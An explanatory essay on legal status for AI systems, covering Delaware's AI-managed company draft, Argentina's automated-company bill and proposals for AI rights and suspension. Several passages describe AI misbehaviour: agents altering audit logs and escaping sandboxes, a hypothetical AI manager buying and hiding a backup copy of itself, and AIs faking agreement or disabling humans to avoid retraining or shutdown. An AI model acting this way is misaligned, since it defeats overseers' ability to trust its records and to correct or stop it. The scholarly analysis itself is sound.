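Copying makes equitable self-ownership harder to apply to an AI system than to a cat. Favre would give ownership of a cloned animal to whoever owns the source of its DNA, and he doesn't say that the clone would inherit equitable title to itself. By analogy, the firm could copy the system, run the copy as ordinary property, and leave the original in storage, where it would keep its rights but earn nothing. If the legislature extended the title to every copy instead, the firm might need a judge's permission to delete a backup. A rule that protected at least one copy would be more practical, but it would fully protect the system's welfare only if losing the other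 copies didn't harm the system.

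## Companies run by AI: the Delaware and Argentine drafts

American company law may already let software run a legal person, without any new statute about AI. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible company whose investors are called "members", could be used this way. Say a woman forms an LLC and becomes its only member. She signs an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company's internal affairs, which requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. Then she resigns. In many states an LLC with no members dissolves after a set period, often 90 days, but Bayern thought that under some statutes the operating agreement could override this rule. The program would then control a company that could own property, make contracts and go to court, and no human could overrule the program.

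Where a statute requires a member, two such companies could be each other's only member, much like Iwai's self-owning companies. It is doubtful whether judges would accept any of this. The legislatures that wrote these statutes were almost certainly not thinking of software, and it is strange to call something an agreement after every party has left it. Government Technology reports that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI agent probably couldn't even start an LLC under the state's present rules because the process has too many human steps.

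Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took Bayern's argument seriously in 2018 and found the prospect alarming. Criminals or terrorists could give such a company money and a goal and then disappear, and the threat of prison would not deter the program they left behind. He also doubted that states would close the loophole, because they compete for the fees that companies pay, and a company turned away by one state could register in another.

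According to John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, he and the law professor Daniel Gervais argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by an AI agent. In a newspaper article that autumn, Gervais and Nay (2023) argued that AI should be subject to at least all the laws that bind a human. According to an article on Technical.ly, courts could order an AI-run LLC to pay damages, and an AI responsible for keeping the company insured would have an incentive to obey the law. As with an ownerless agent, this depends on the program's design.

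The idea has since become a legislative proposal. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez announced in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that Delaware wants to test a new kind of company managed by an AI agent.

### One member and an AI manager

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, creates a new form of company in its chapter 81, the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC can have any lawful purpose except banking. It has exactly one member, who puts in the money and receives the profits, and its manager must be an AI agent. The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts to implement "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". Software that chose its own goals would not fit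 this definition, so an AIC's manager always has an assigned purpose.

The company is the legal person, and the AI system works for it. Some news reports confuse the two. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, for example, says the agent itself could own assets and file lawsuits, but the draft gives those powers to the company. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" only in provisions about the manager. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, imagines a bigger change, in which the law makes a self-aware AI a legal person instead of the firm's property, so that it could be a director or even a member of the firm.

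The draft also rules out Bayern's memberless company. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and one AIC can't be the member of another, so two AICs can't own each other.

Accounts differ on whether the member can be a human being. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that it can be "a person or an entity", and the law firm Fasken agrees in its commentary *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Chapter 81 allows an individual, but it is subject to chapter 80, which sets up a supervised trial called a regulatory sandbox. Under chapter 80, only an entity can apply, an individual does not count as an entity, and the applicant must become the member. A human being therefore could not apply to be the member during the trial. This is a small obstacle, because anyone can form a Delaware LLC and apply through it. Chapter 81's wider definition would matter more if Delaware kept the chapter after the trial.

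### When the member has to pay

The draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC is meant to give its owner limited liability, like any LLC. But the draft adds the condition that the owner must keep the company "adequately capitalized". The company must have enough capital for its kind of business, and be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time. It must hold a minimum amount in cash or something close to cash. Its assets must also exceed that minimum plus all its liabilities, including possible ones such as those from a pending lawsuit.

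The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If it were $100,000, a company with $500,000 of assets, including $150,000 in cash, and $300,000 of debts would pass the last two tests. If it then faced a lawsuit likely to cost $200,000, it would fail.

If the company is adequately capitalised, a victim can't hold the member liable just by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or that the AI was the member's agent. Without this rule, the agency argument would be strong, because if a firm sets up an LLC and has its own software run it, a victim could plausibly claim that the software was working for the firm. The member loses this protection if it uses the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or lets it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. "Wilful" here includes cases where someone merely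 should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

Many legal rules depend on what a defendant knew or intended. The draft replaces any inquiry into the AI's mind with two presumptions. A court would presume that the agent and the company know whatever the agent can derive from its training, which is very broad for a system trained on a large part of the internet. It would also presume that the agent intends whatever consequences a prudent person would foresee.

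What happens after a big accident is less clear. Suppose the company with $500,000 gives a builder faulty calculations that cause $3 million of damage. The company is no longer adequately capitalised, and the member has a duty to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", which the company's creditors can enforce. Read literally, this would make the member put in more than $2.9 million, and its limited liability would not protect it. But another section protects the member from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A judge would have to decide which provision prevails. Zeberkiewicz's stated aim favours the member, but he may not have achieved it. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has also questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection.

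### The trial, the logs and the power to terminate

A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, would decide which applicants could form an AIC. It could exempt applicants from regulations they had named in advance, and nobody could appeal its decision to admit or refuse them. Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment.

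An AIC could do its test business only with other entities, and would first have to tell them that it was a temporary experiment the state did not endorse. Consumers therefore could not be its customers, although an AIC could still injure a bystander.

The AI manager would have to document every action in a signed record. The member would have to keep the company's records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the trial. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* reports that Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee behind the draft, said an attorney would review the logs. The June draft doesn't require this review, but the committee could make it a condition of entry. Fasken points out that AI agents have manipulated records and audit logs in recent security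 incidents, so an inspector may not be able to rely on a log that the agent wrote about itself.

Applicants must also swear that they have "the technical and operational ability to terminate" their AI agent when the trial ends, or earlier if officials withdraw permission. The draft doesn't define termination, which could mean stopping the agent or deleting it. The clause seems intended to ensure that someone can stop an agent that is doing harm. A firm could probably satisfy it by switching the agent off and keeping a copy, though the draft doesn't require the firm to keep one.

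### Who owns the agent and whom it serves

No clause specifies who owns the AI agent. The member's first contribution must be in cash or a near equivalent, so the company doesn't automatically receive the software. Under ordinary property law, the agent would belong to the member, to the company if the member had transferred it, or to an outside developer who had licensed it out. The clause on termination refers to "the eligible sandbox applicant's AI agent", which suggests that the drafters expected the member to own it.

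Whoever the owner is, the member has the legal power to choose the agent and to change its "structure, abilities, and training". A parent company that can replace a subsidiary's directors can't change their judgement in this way. If the company loses its AI manager, the member runs the business and has 30 days to appoint another. The company continues throughout, so the same legal person could have any number of AI managers in succession.

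| | The company | The member | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it owns | The business's assets | The right to the profits | Nothing |
| What it must do | Pay its debts | Show the company loyalty and care | Follow the operating agreement |
| Can it enforce the operating agreement? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it start a lawsuit for the company? | Only through the member | Yes | No |
| Who can end it? | The member, or a court for cause | Its own owners, under ordinary company law | Its owner |

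The agent works for the company and must obey an operating agreement that it never signs and cannot enforce. Nobody owes the agent any duty, but the member owes the company duties of loyalty and care. This looks like a great improvement on *Anadarko*, where the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary had to serve only the parent, because here the parent has duties to the subsidiary.

But only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name, so the member would have to sue itself. A bankruptcy trustee might be able to bring the claim later, for the benefit of creditors. Read literally, the Delaware House of Representatives draft wouldn't let the AI manager sue a customer over an unpaid bill, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction.

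### Argentina's human administrator

On 1 June 2026, the day before the date on Delaware's draft, Argentina's government announced that it was sending the Senate a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* quotes the bill's definition of an "automated company", which does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. The company pays from its own assets for any damage these systems cause. An official gave the example of a program that writes news articles and that a newspaper could hire as a company. According to El Cronista, existing Argentine law requires a company to have people behind it, either human beings or legal persons that human beings represent.

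President Javier Milei promoted automated companies as "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari responded that giving AI too much power could make companies less accountable. His warning applies better to the companies Milei described than to those in the bill, which is more cautious. CNA reported in July that every automated company would need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would still have to supervise the results. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, pointed out that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

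The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional but that a human would have to answer for the company's debts. The claim about debts may be too strong. The Argentine bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on blockchain code. According to Fossaceca's *Algocracia y DAO*, their administrators are responsible for harm they cause through deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, or breaking the law or their instructions, while the organisation pays for harm that results from how the code works. If the rule for automated companies is similar, the administrator would answer for misconduct but not for all of the company's debts.

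Under the Argentine draft, a human administrator holds office, and a judge can question that person about what the AI did. Under the Delaware draft, the AI holds office instead, and the people behind the member can leave the business to it. Argentina's arrangement seems better for victims, but perhaps only slightly. The lawyer Pablo Serdán, quoted by Pessarini in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, thinks it would be hard to prove that an administrator acted maliciously or carelessly when an algorithm made the decision.

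Delaware's draft also has safeguards that Argentina's lacks. The Argentine bill draws on an academic proposal by Emiliano Kargieman, head of the satellite company Satellogic, that included supervisory bodies, insurance, a human committee that would share liability for damage, and an off switch. Critics told Pessarini that the bill specifies none of these. A separate bill from Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* ("Regime of Corporate Modernization, Agile Jurisdiction and Human Responsibility"), also covers automated companies.

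### Critics and sponsors in Delaware

In late October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. He was concerned that the AIC could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors" from responsibility for reckless actions, and that hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including officials' AI chat logs, by 9 November, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*.

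Comer had some reason to ask about outside influence. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework with industry, and Delaware Public Media reports that the state paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. Meyer replied that the letter had arrived days before an election and that he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. The Democrats then won the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Comer will therefore lose his chairmanship in January, and a Democrat will decide whether to pursue the inquiry.

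Several law professors share his worry about liability. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall plan for dealing with the damage that AI-run companies might do. Andrew Baker of the University of California expects "an overly generous liability shield", in remarks repeated in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thinks the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. Fasken adds that critics think more than the threat of damages keeps companies honest. Human managers also worry about their jobs, their reputations and prison, and some are guided by conscience.

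David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem". A firm can already use AI agents inside an ordinary LLC and have limited liability. An AIC would mainly add exemptions from some state rules and protection from the claim that the AI was the owner's agent. Critics worry most about these additions.

The sponsors argue that companies will use autonomous agents whatever Delaware does, and that a ban would send the business abroad or onto anonymous networks. They say a registered company would give victims somebody to sue and some money to collect, and a supervised trial, or sandbox, would give legislators evidence before they made permanent rules. AI agents were escaping at the time from sealed computer systems that are also called sandboxes, so Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, had to explain the plan. He compared the difference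 between the two to that between a firewall and a fire code, since Delaware's sandbox is a set of rules.

Victims benefit from having a registered defendant with money, especially compared with an ownerless agent. But the people most likely to leave victims with nobody to sue are also the least likely to apply to a state committee. The trial might also produce evidence too late. If officials took the full six months allowed to open the sandbox, it would close just as the Act expired. The committee's final report would not be due until six months after that, so legislators would have to decide whether to extend the Act before the report came out.

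Delaware also has a financial reason to go ahead. Taxes and fees from companies provide about a third of the state's budget, and Patibanda-Sanchez said in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". In April the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, and Meyer answered "On it!" Milei announced that Argentina was open for business. This is close to the competition that LoPucki feared, although Delaware has rejected the memberless companies that he feared most.

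### Many small companies on one model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank offered a more precise objection in November 2026. He treats legal personality for AI as a grant of limited liability, and asks when owners would still have a reason to be careful. A new AI company costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many companies with very little money in each. Zucca concludes that this makes capital requirements for each company ineffective (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

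An example with invented numbers shows why. A firm uses AI agents for ten engineering contracts a year. Each contract has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs 5 million dollars, so the expected damage is 500,000 dollars a year. Human checks would cost the firm 200,000 dollars a year and halve the risk. They would prevent an average of 250,000 dollars of damage a year, so they are worth having. The table shows what the checks would save the firm.

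| How the firm organises the business | Paid to victims per accident | Expected payments per year | Yearly saving from the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 10 million | 5 million | About 500,000 | About 250,000 |
| Ten companies with 100,000 each | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Ten companies with 4 million each | 4 million | 400,000 | 200,000 |

With one company, the firm would pay for the checks. With ten small companies, the checks would save it only 5,000 dollars, and the victims of each accident would be 4.9 million dollars short. For the checks to break even, the state would have to require each company to hold 4 million, or 40 million in total, four times what the single company held. Zucca would instead add up liability across all companies under common control. In this example, the ten small companies have only 1 million between them, so the rule would have to reach the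 owner's money too.

A second problem is that many companies may run on the same model, while insurance works best when accidents happen independently. If one defect made all ten contracts fail in the same year, the damage would be 50 million dollars, and even the single company could pay only a fifth of it. The developer is in the best position to prevent such a defect, but Zucca argues that developers currently bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. He wants them to be liable for that harm and to hold capital to cover it.

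He also criticises capital rules like the 99.5 per cent standard for insurers, under which a firm must be able to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the shared defect would strike once in 250 years, a company could meet that standard without setting anything aside for it.

Delaware's draft deals with some of this. Applicants must apply separately for each product they test, and an AIC must have enough capital for its particular business, not just the minimum. But the draft doesn't limit how many AICs one member can hold or impose special liability on developers. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so splitting a business among ten AICs would cost a firm little, and the state would collect ten times as much tax. A small trial with hand-picked applicants probably wouldn't reveal the problem, which would become serious once anyone could form an AIC for a fee.

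### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. Delaware's legislative session ended on 1 July, as Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026) notes, and nobody had introduced the draft by then. In late October Griffith said that the state's AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the draft to the governor or the legislature. Fasken wrote on 30 November that the draft was pending legislators' return in January 2027. The draft imposes a tax, so passing it would require the votes of three fifths of the members of each chamber. Argentina's bill was still in committee in late September, when Pessarini reported on it.

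### The deletion dispute with an AI manager

Suppose the firm forms an AIC, becomes its member and appoints the AI system as manager. The 2 million dollars would belong to the AIC. If the AIC owed 300,000 dollars for electricity and computing and the minimum capital was 100,000, the firm could take out nearly 1.6 million while the business continued, as long as it left enough capital for that business. It could collect the last 100,000 by dissolving the AIC and paying its creditors. The AI manager could also decide to pay money out to the firm, but the firm could take money out without the manager's agreement.

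The firm could also erase the system if it owned the software. It would then appoint a cheaper agent within 30 days or dissolve the company. If the AIC owned the system instead, erasing it might breach the firm's duty of care to the company, since the system earned 2 million dollars a year, but only the firm could sue on the company's behalf. The Attorney General could go to court if the AIC had no AI agent for 30 days. The judge would probably dissolve the company, which would not restore the system.

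Unlike an idol or a ship, the system could act on its own in some ways because, as manager, it could sign contracts. It might spend 20,000 dollars of the company's money on storing a copy of itself and call this a sensible backup. But it would have to record the purchase. The firm could then read the record, cancel the contract and, if it owned the software, delete the copy. If the system hid the copy, it would break its duty to document its actions, and officials might treat this as the kind of unauthorised activity that the firm's emergency measures are meant to stop.

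Under the Argentine bill, a human administrator would supervise the decision to erase the system. The administrator would have to consider the company's interests, but the reported provisions don't require considering the system's interests.

A small change to Delaware's draft would help the system more. The draft already requires the firm to keep the company's records for two years after the trial, and legislators could require it to keep a copy of the agent for the same period. They would probably do this so that investigators could test the agent after an accident, but it would also delay the agent's erasure by two years.

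## Proposals to make an AI system itself a legal person

Delaware's draft gives legal personality to the company that an AI agent manages, while other proposals would give it to the AI system itself. Supporters of these other proposals have very different aims, including protecting the system, compensating accident victims and creating a reliable business partner.

Kurki's chapter on AI separates these aims into three contexts. In the ultimate-value context, the question is whether the system's good counts for its own sake, as a child's does. Such a system would need the passive incidents of legal personhood, such as protection from destruction, even if it were as helpless as a baby. In the responsibility context, a legislature could make a system liable for injuries it causes, which is an onerous incident, but the victim gains nothing unless the system also owns something. In the commercial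 context, a system needs active incidents, such as the power to make contracts, and an account from which to pay.

An AI system could qualify for legal personhood in one context but not in others. A trading program might handle contracts better than most people but have no welfare interests. Another system might be able to suffer but be very bad at business. Leibo and colleagues therefore want legislators to give each kind of system its own bundle of rights and responsibilities. They expect firms to own some AI systems while similar systems run without an owner, and they doubt that an all-or-nothing status could fit both.

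### Electronic persons and their owners

The best-known official proposal came in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a new legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the aim was to give victims someone to claim from if nobody could trace an accident to a particular human's fault.

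In 2018, 285 politicians, researchers and other experts signed an open letter against making AI systems legal persons. They found it counterintuitive to call machines persons when they lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency. The European Commission never proposed the new status. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always comes from somebody building, using or interfering with them. The EU instead updated its product liability rules in 2024 so that they clearly cover software.

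The letter's objection would also rule out legal personality for companies, which have no self-awareness either. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a better objection in their 2017 article *Of, for, and by the People*. They accepted that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, but they expected people to use that status to avoid liability. A firm could give its riskiest work to an AI system that owned very little, and victims would then have a claim against a defendant that could not pay.

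They compared this with the International Tin Council, which a group of governments had set up to support the price of tin. The council collapsed in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. It was a legal person separate from its members, and the House of Lords held in 1989 that its creditors could not make the governments pay.

Chesterman applies the argument to driverless cars. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which owns nothing. He thinks the comparison with companies hides this danger, because engineers could design a system to act autonomously and then say they had no control over it. He also does not think business requires the change. American law already recognises contracts that software makes for its users, and a mistake by the software binds the user just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. In his view,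 most legal systems could give AI systems personality, but none has to, and all should refrain for now.

This is a strong argument against making a firm's AI system liable instead of the firm, but a weaker one against making both liable. Alexander and colleagues point out that employers can be held liable for what their employees do, and parents for what their children do, even though employees and children are legal persons. A legislature could likewise make an AI system a legal person and still make the firm pay. But the victim would then rely on the firm's money, so the system's personality would add very little.

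The "canine" framework, a proposal from Harvard, uses a simpler rule that would make owners liable for their AI systems as dog owners are for their dogs. A dog is legally an object, but it can injure people, and in many American states its owner must pay for a bite even if the dog has never bitten anyone before. Alexander and colleagues doubt that the rule will always transfer smoothly, since an AI system is less predictable than a dog. But an owner who must pay even for a bite that nobody could have predicted has a reason to buy insurance or do without the dog.

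An AI system's owner is harder to identify than a dog's. A dog usually has one keeper, but one firm may develop an AI model and another may run it and give it instructions. California avoids choosing between them. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), nobody who developed, modified or used an AI system can now defend a lawsuit there by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

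None of this is meant to help the AI system. A firm that has to pay for every error its AI makes has a good reason to erase it, just as an owner who has to pay for every bite has a good reason to have the dog put down.

### Rights to trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) also starts from fear of AI. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to build systems that can plan as well as people can but have goals people do not share. Humans would want to erase or retrain such a system, so it would have a reason to disable them first, and they would have a reason to act before it did. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both attack than if neither does.

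"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who damage it. Humans and AI systems could then trade with each other repeatedly, and either side would lose the gains from future trade if it attacked the other. In the paper's model, a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection that cruelty laws give animals, would make little difference to whether they attack each other.

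The table illustrates the argument with invented numbers. It shows how many points the AI system gets, and the same reasoning applies to humans.

| What the AI system does | If humans hold off | If humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5 | 1 |
| Holds off, with no trade | 3 | 0 |
| Holds off and keeps its gains from trade | 7 | 0 |
| Holds off, but its owner takes those gains | 3 | 0 |

Without trade, the system does better by attacking whether or not humans attack. If it trades and keeps its gains, it does better by not attacking, provided that humans don't attack either. It should still attack if it expects them to, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The argument also depends on each side having something the other wants. A system that could easily do everything humans do might gain too little from trading with them.

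As the last row shows, the system gains nothing from trade if its owner can take whatever it earns. In this example, trade is worth 4 points to the system, which must keep more than 2 of them to have a reason to hold off.

A statute forbidding the firm that owns the system to take its money would not be enough. The firm could retrain the system until it gladly signed the money over, and a contract means little when one party can change what the other wants. The firm could also refuse to run the system, or erase it and claim the money as an inheritance. For the system's property rights to be worth much, the firm would have to give up at least part of its freedom to retrain and destroy the system. A proposal that begins with commerce therefore needs some of the passive incidents as well.

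The Roman *peculium* is an example of property rights without those limits. It was a fund that a master set aside for a slave to manage, and Chesterman notes that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have compared AI systems to slaves who traded with one. The fund legally belonged to the master, who could take it back. People who traded with the slave could sue the master up to the value of the fund. Some slaves bought their freedom with the money, but they needed the master's consent. If the firm in the deletion dispute gave its system a fund of 200,000 dollars on these terms, the firm and its customers would know the limit of the firm's liability, but the system would gain hardly anything.

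In 2025 the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, money for charity in return for its cooperation, and donated to a charity it picked. Claude could not own the money or sue for it, so the deal depended on the researchers keeping their word. Alexander and colleagues suggest that a model with its own assets could rely on such offers more safely.

### A company's status or a human being's

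According to Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Salib and Goldstein have in mind the kind of personhood that companies have. In an earlier article with Pinard, Alexander and Simon explain why they consider this the wrong kind for an AI system that people treat as one of themselves.

The article contrasts two legal traditions: fictional personhood, for companies and similar bodies, and legal identity, for human beings. The state creates fictional personhood for a public purpose, decides which rights come with it and can take it away. A state records a human being's legal identity, usually with a birth certificate, but does not create the person or the person's basic rights, such as the rights to life and to freedom from slavery.

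Alexander and colleagues find three faults with fictional personhood for AI:

- **It belongs to something else.** If Grandpa sets up a company for his art supply shop, he and the company are different persons, and a court that dissolves the company does not dissolve Grandpa. A company set up around an AI system would likewise be separate from the system. Grandpa can at least run his company, whereas the system would still be an object and would have no right to run anything.
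- **The state can take it back.** Courts can dissolve a company or disregard it, and legislatures can change its rights.
- **It comes with the wrong rights.** A company cannot vote and has no right to liberty of the kind that protects people from slavery.

They therefore prefer legal identity, but only for a small class of future systems. Today's chatbots would remain objects. A system that passed the tests would receive something like an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. They admit that legislators would struggle to define the tests, but the diplomats who wrote the 1951 refugee convention also disagreed deeply about who counts as a refugee, and their definition is still in use.

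Their argument does not assume that any system will have welfare interests. They expect that people will want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and that the robots may ask for the same things. They think judges would have to contradict themselves if the law still classified the robots as objects. The former federal judge Katherine Forrest reaches a similar view of the corporate form from a different starting point. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024) expects judges to face difficult ethical questions as AI's cognitive abilities grow. Alexander and colleagues report that she thinks a company's status would probably not suit a sentient system.

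The point about the state taking rights back seems right, and wholly owned subsidiaries show that shareholders can be just as dangerous as the state. The prediction about contradictions is less convincing. People already leave money for their dogs, and legislatures responded by creating the pet trust without making dogs legal persons. Alexander and colleagues also argue that mixed statuses are likely to fail, and point out that treating enslaved people as both persons and objects produced incoherent law and eventually war. But a consistent slave code would have been no better for the people living under it, and companies have long been both persons and things without company law collapsing.

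Legal identity would settle the deletion dispute more firmly than any other status. The firm could not own the system, because nobody may own a being with a right to freedom from slavery. The firm also could not erase the system, and the 2 million dollars would belong to the system unless the two had agreed otherwise. A firm that expected this would have a strong incentive to build systems that narrowly failed the tests.

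*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI systems will fake agreement and plot a takeover if they must serve human values while humans deny them those same values. It concludes that they should have a right to change themselves and a right against any outside interference without their consent. It dismisses the objection that companies own these systems by comparing it to a slaveholder's claim that enslaved people were his property. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks present ownership settles the question, but it does not show that any AI system resembles an enslaved person in the ways that made slavery wrong.

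### Suspension and the fear of losing control

Several prominent figures in AI, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, oppose rights for AI systems because they fear that people would no longer be allowed to switch off a dangerous one. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue more broadly that a being deserves the rights of a human only if it has a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can go well or badly for it. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes any consciousness unlikely, and that even if today's systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood. They think the swarm-like way these systems run makes the problem worse.

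Hoel and Aguirre are equally opposed to treating an AI system like a company. They think almost any right would lead step by step to a "rights monster" that leaves humans without power. The history of American companies partly supports this fear. Companies became legal persons so that they could do business, but the US Supreme Court upheld their right to political speech in 2010 and the religious freedom of privately held companies in 2014. This has not happened to other juristic persons. Ships have been defendants for centuries without gaining any rights, and Justice Chandrachud would not give the god Ayyappa constitutional rights. Hoel and Aguirre's example from Delaware is also weaker than they suggest, because the AIC's human-controlled member can replace the AI agent at any time.

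They recommend that humans control every AI system, that every system be registered, and that courts be able to read its decisions. They also want developers to build networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly advises against building a system that might or might not be a person, because people would then have to risk either sacrificing human lives for something with no interests worth the sacrifice or doing it a terrible wrong.

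Alexander and Simon ask what the law should do if somebody builds one anyway. They answer the fear about the off-switch by distinguishing it, as a way to suspend a system, from a kill switch, which deletes the system. If a system had a right to continue existing, deleting it would violate that right, but suspending it would not, as long as somebody kept its current state and its weights, the numbers set during training that make the model what it is. Suspension would only limit the system's liberty, and courts already allow governments to do that to people to protect others, for example through quarantine. Suspension might even be easier on the system than quarantine is on a person, because a suspended system would experience nothing and would not age.

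*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* sketches a procedure in which a trusted monitoring system, not itself a person, would suspend any AI person that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart it. An agent the suspended system had named in advance would speak for it. The board would review the case at fixed intervals, because a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion. The government might also have to justify each extension. Deletion would be possible only after a trial for a grave crime, under the same standards as the death penalty.

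Alexander and Simon think this could make people safer, because a system that expects to be restarted has less reason to resist being switched off than one that expects the shutdown to be permanent. President Milei made a blunter version of the argument in his reply to Harari. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), he said that AI agents would be easier for officials to control as legal persons, because officials could fine, disable or dissolve them.

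The distinction answers the claim that rights would outlaw the off-switch, but not Hoel and Aguirre's wider worry, because a system that stayed within the law could still become rich and influential, and nobody would have grounds to suspend it. The plan also requires a working monitor and a way to reach every running copy. Not every supporter of AI rights would accept it, because the right against interference in *Against Coercion* would forbid suspending a system without its consent.

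Firms that own AI systems switch them off every day because nobody is paying for them. Alexander and Simon consider a right to electricity but don't endorse one. Without such a right, a system with a right to exist could stay off forever because it had run out of money, even though they regard permanent suspension as no better than deletion.

### What American states have banned

Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Idaho prohibited it in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies from recognising AI systems, rivers, land, plants or animals as legal persons.

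More bills followed in 2026. In January, an Oklahoma legislator, Cody Maynard, proposed a ban on AI personhood on the grounds that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that he mainly wanted to stop companies from blaming an AI system for a car crash or for a chatbot's harmful advice to a child. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, describes a similar bill by Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, that would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

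These bans do less than their supporters and critics may think. They would mainly stop a judge from declaring an AI system a person, as judges in Uttarakhand did with the Ganges. They do not determine who must pay for a crash, and California dealt with blame-shifting without mentioning personhood. A ban would not obviously affect a company run by an AI system, since the company is the legal person. A legislature could still protect AI systems as objects, as cruelty laws protect animals, and a later legislature could repeal the ban.

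### A promise and a guardian

A firm could also protect its systems voluntarily. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it used heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company existed. It gave the models' possible welfare as one reason. Alexander and Simon cite the promise as evidence that suspension need not bankrupt a developer.

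But the models can't enforce the promise. A model is not a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract or go to court, and nobody has the job of suing on its behalf. Anthropic could change its policy. If the company failed, its creditors could have the weights sold to a buyer who had made no such promise. Anthropic also said that it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them.

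A guardian could turn such a promise into a duty that somebody can enforce. Suppose that the firm in the deletion dispute continues to own its AI system, and that a legislature adopts these rules:

1. When the firm puts the system into service, it deposits a sealed copy with an independent custodian.
2. The firm pays 5 per cent of the system's earnings into a fund for keeping that copy.
3. Before erasing its own last copy, the firm gives 90 days' public notice, and a judge appoints a guardian for the system.
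4. The guardian can ask the judge to have the sealed copy kept, but may not run the system, sell it or take money from the fund.
5. The judge can allow the custodian to erase the copy only if that would be better for the system or if nobody can store it safely.

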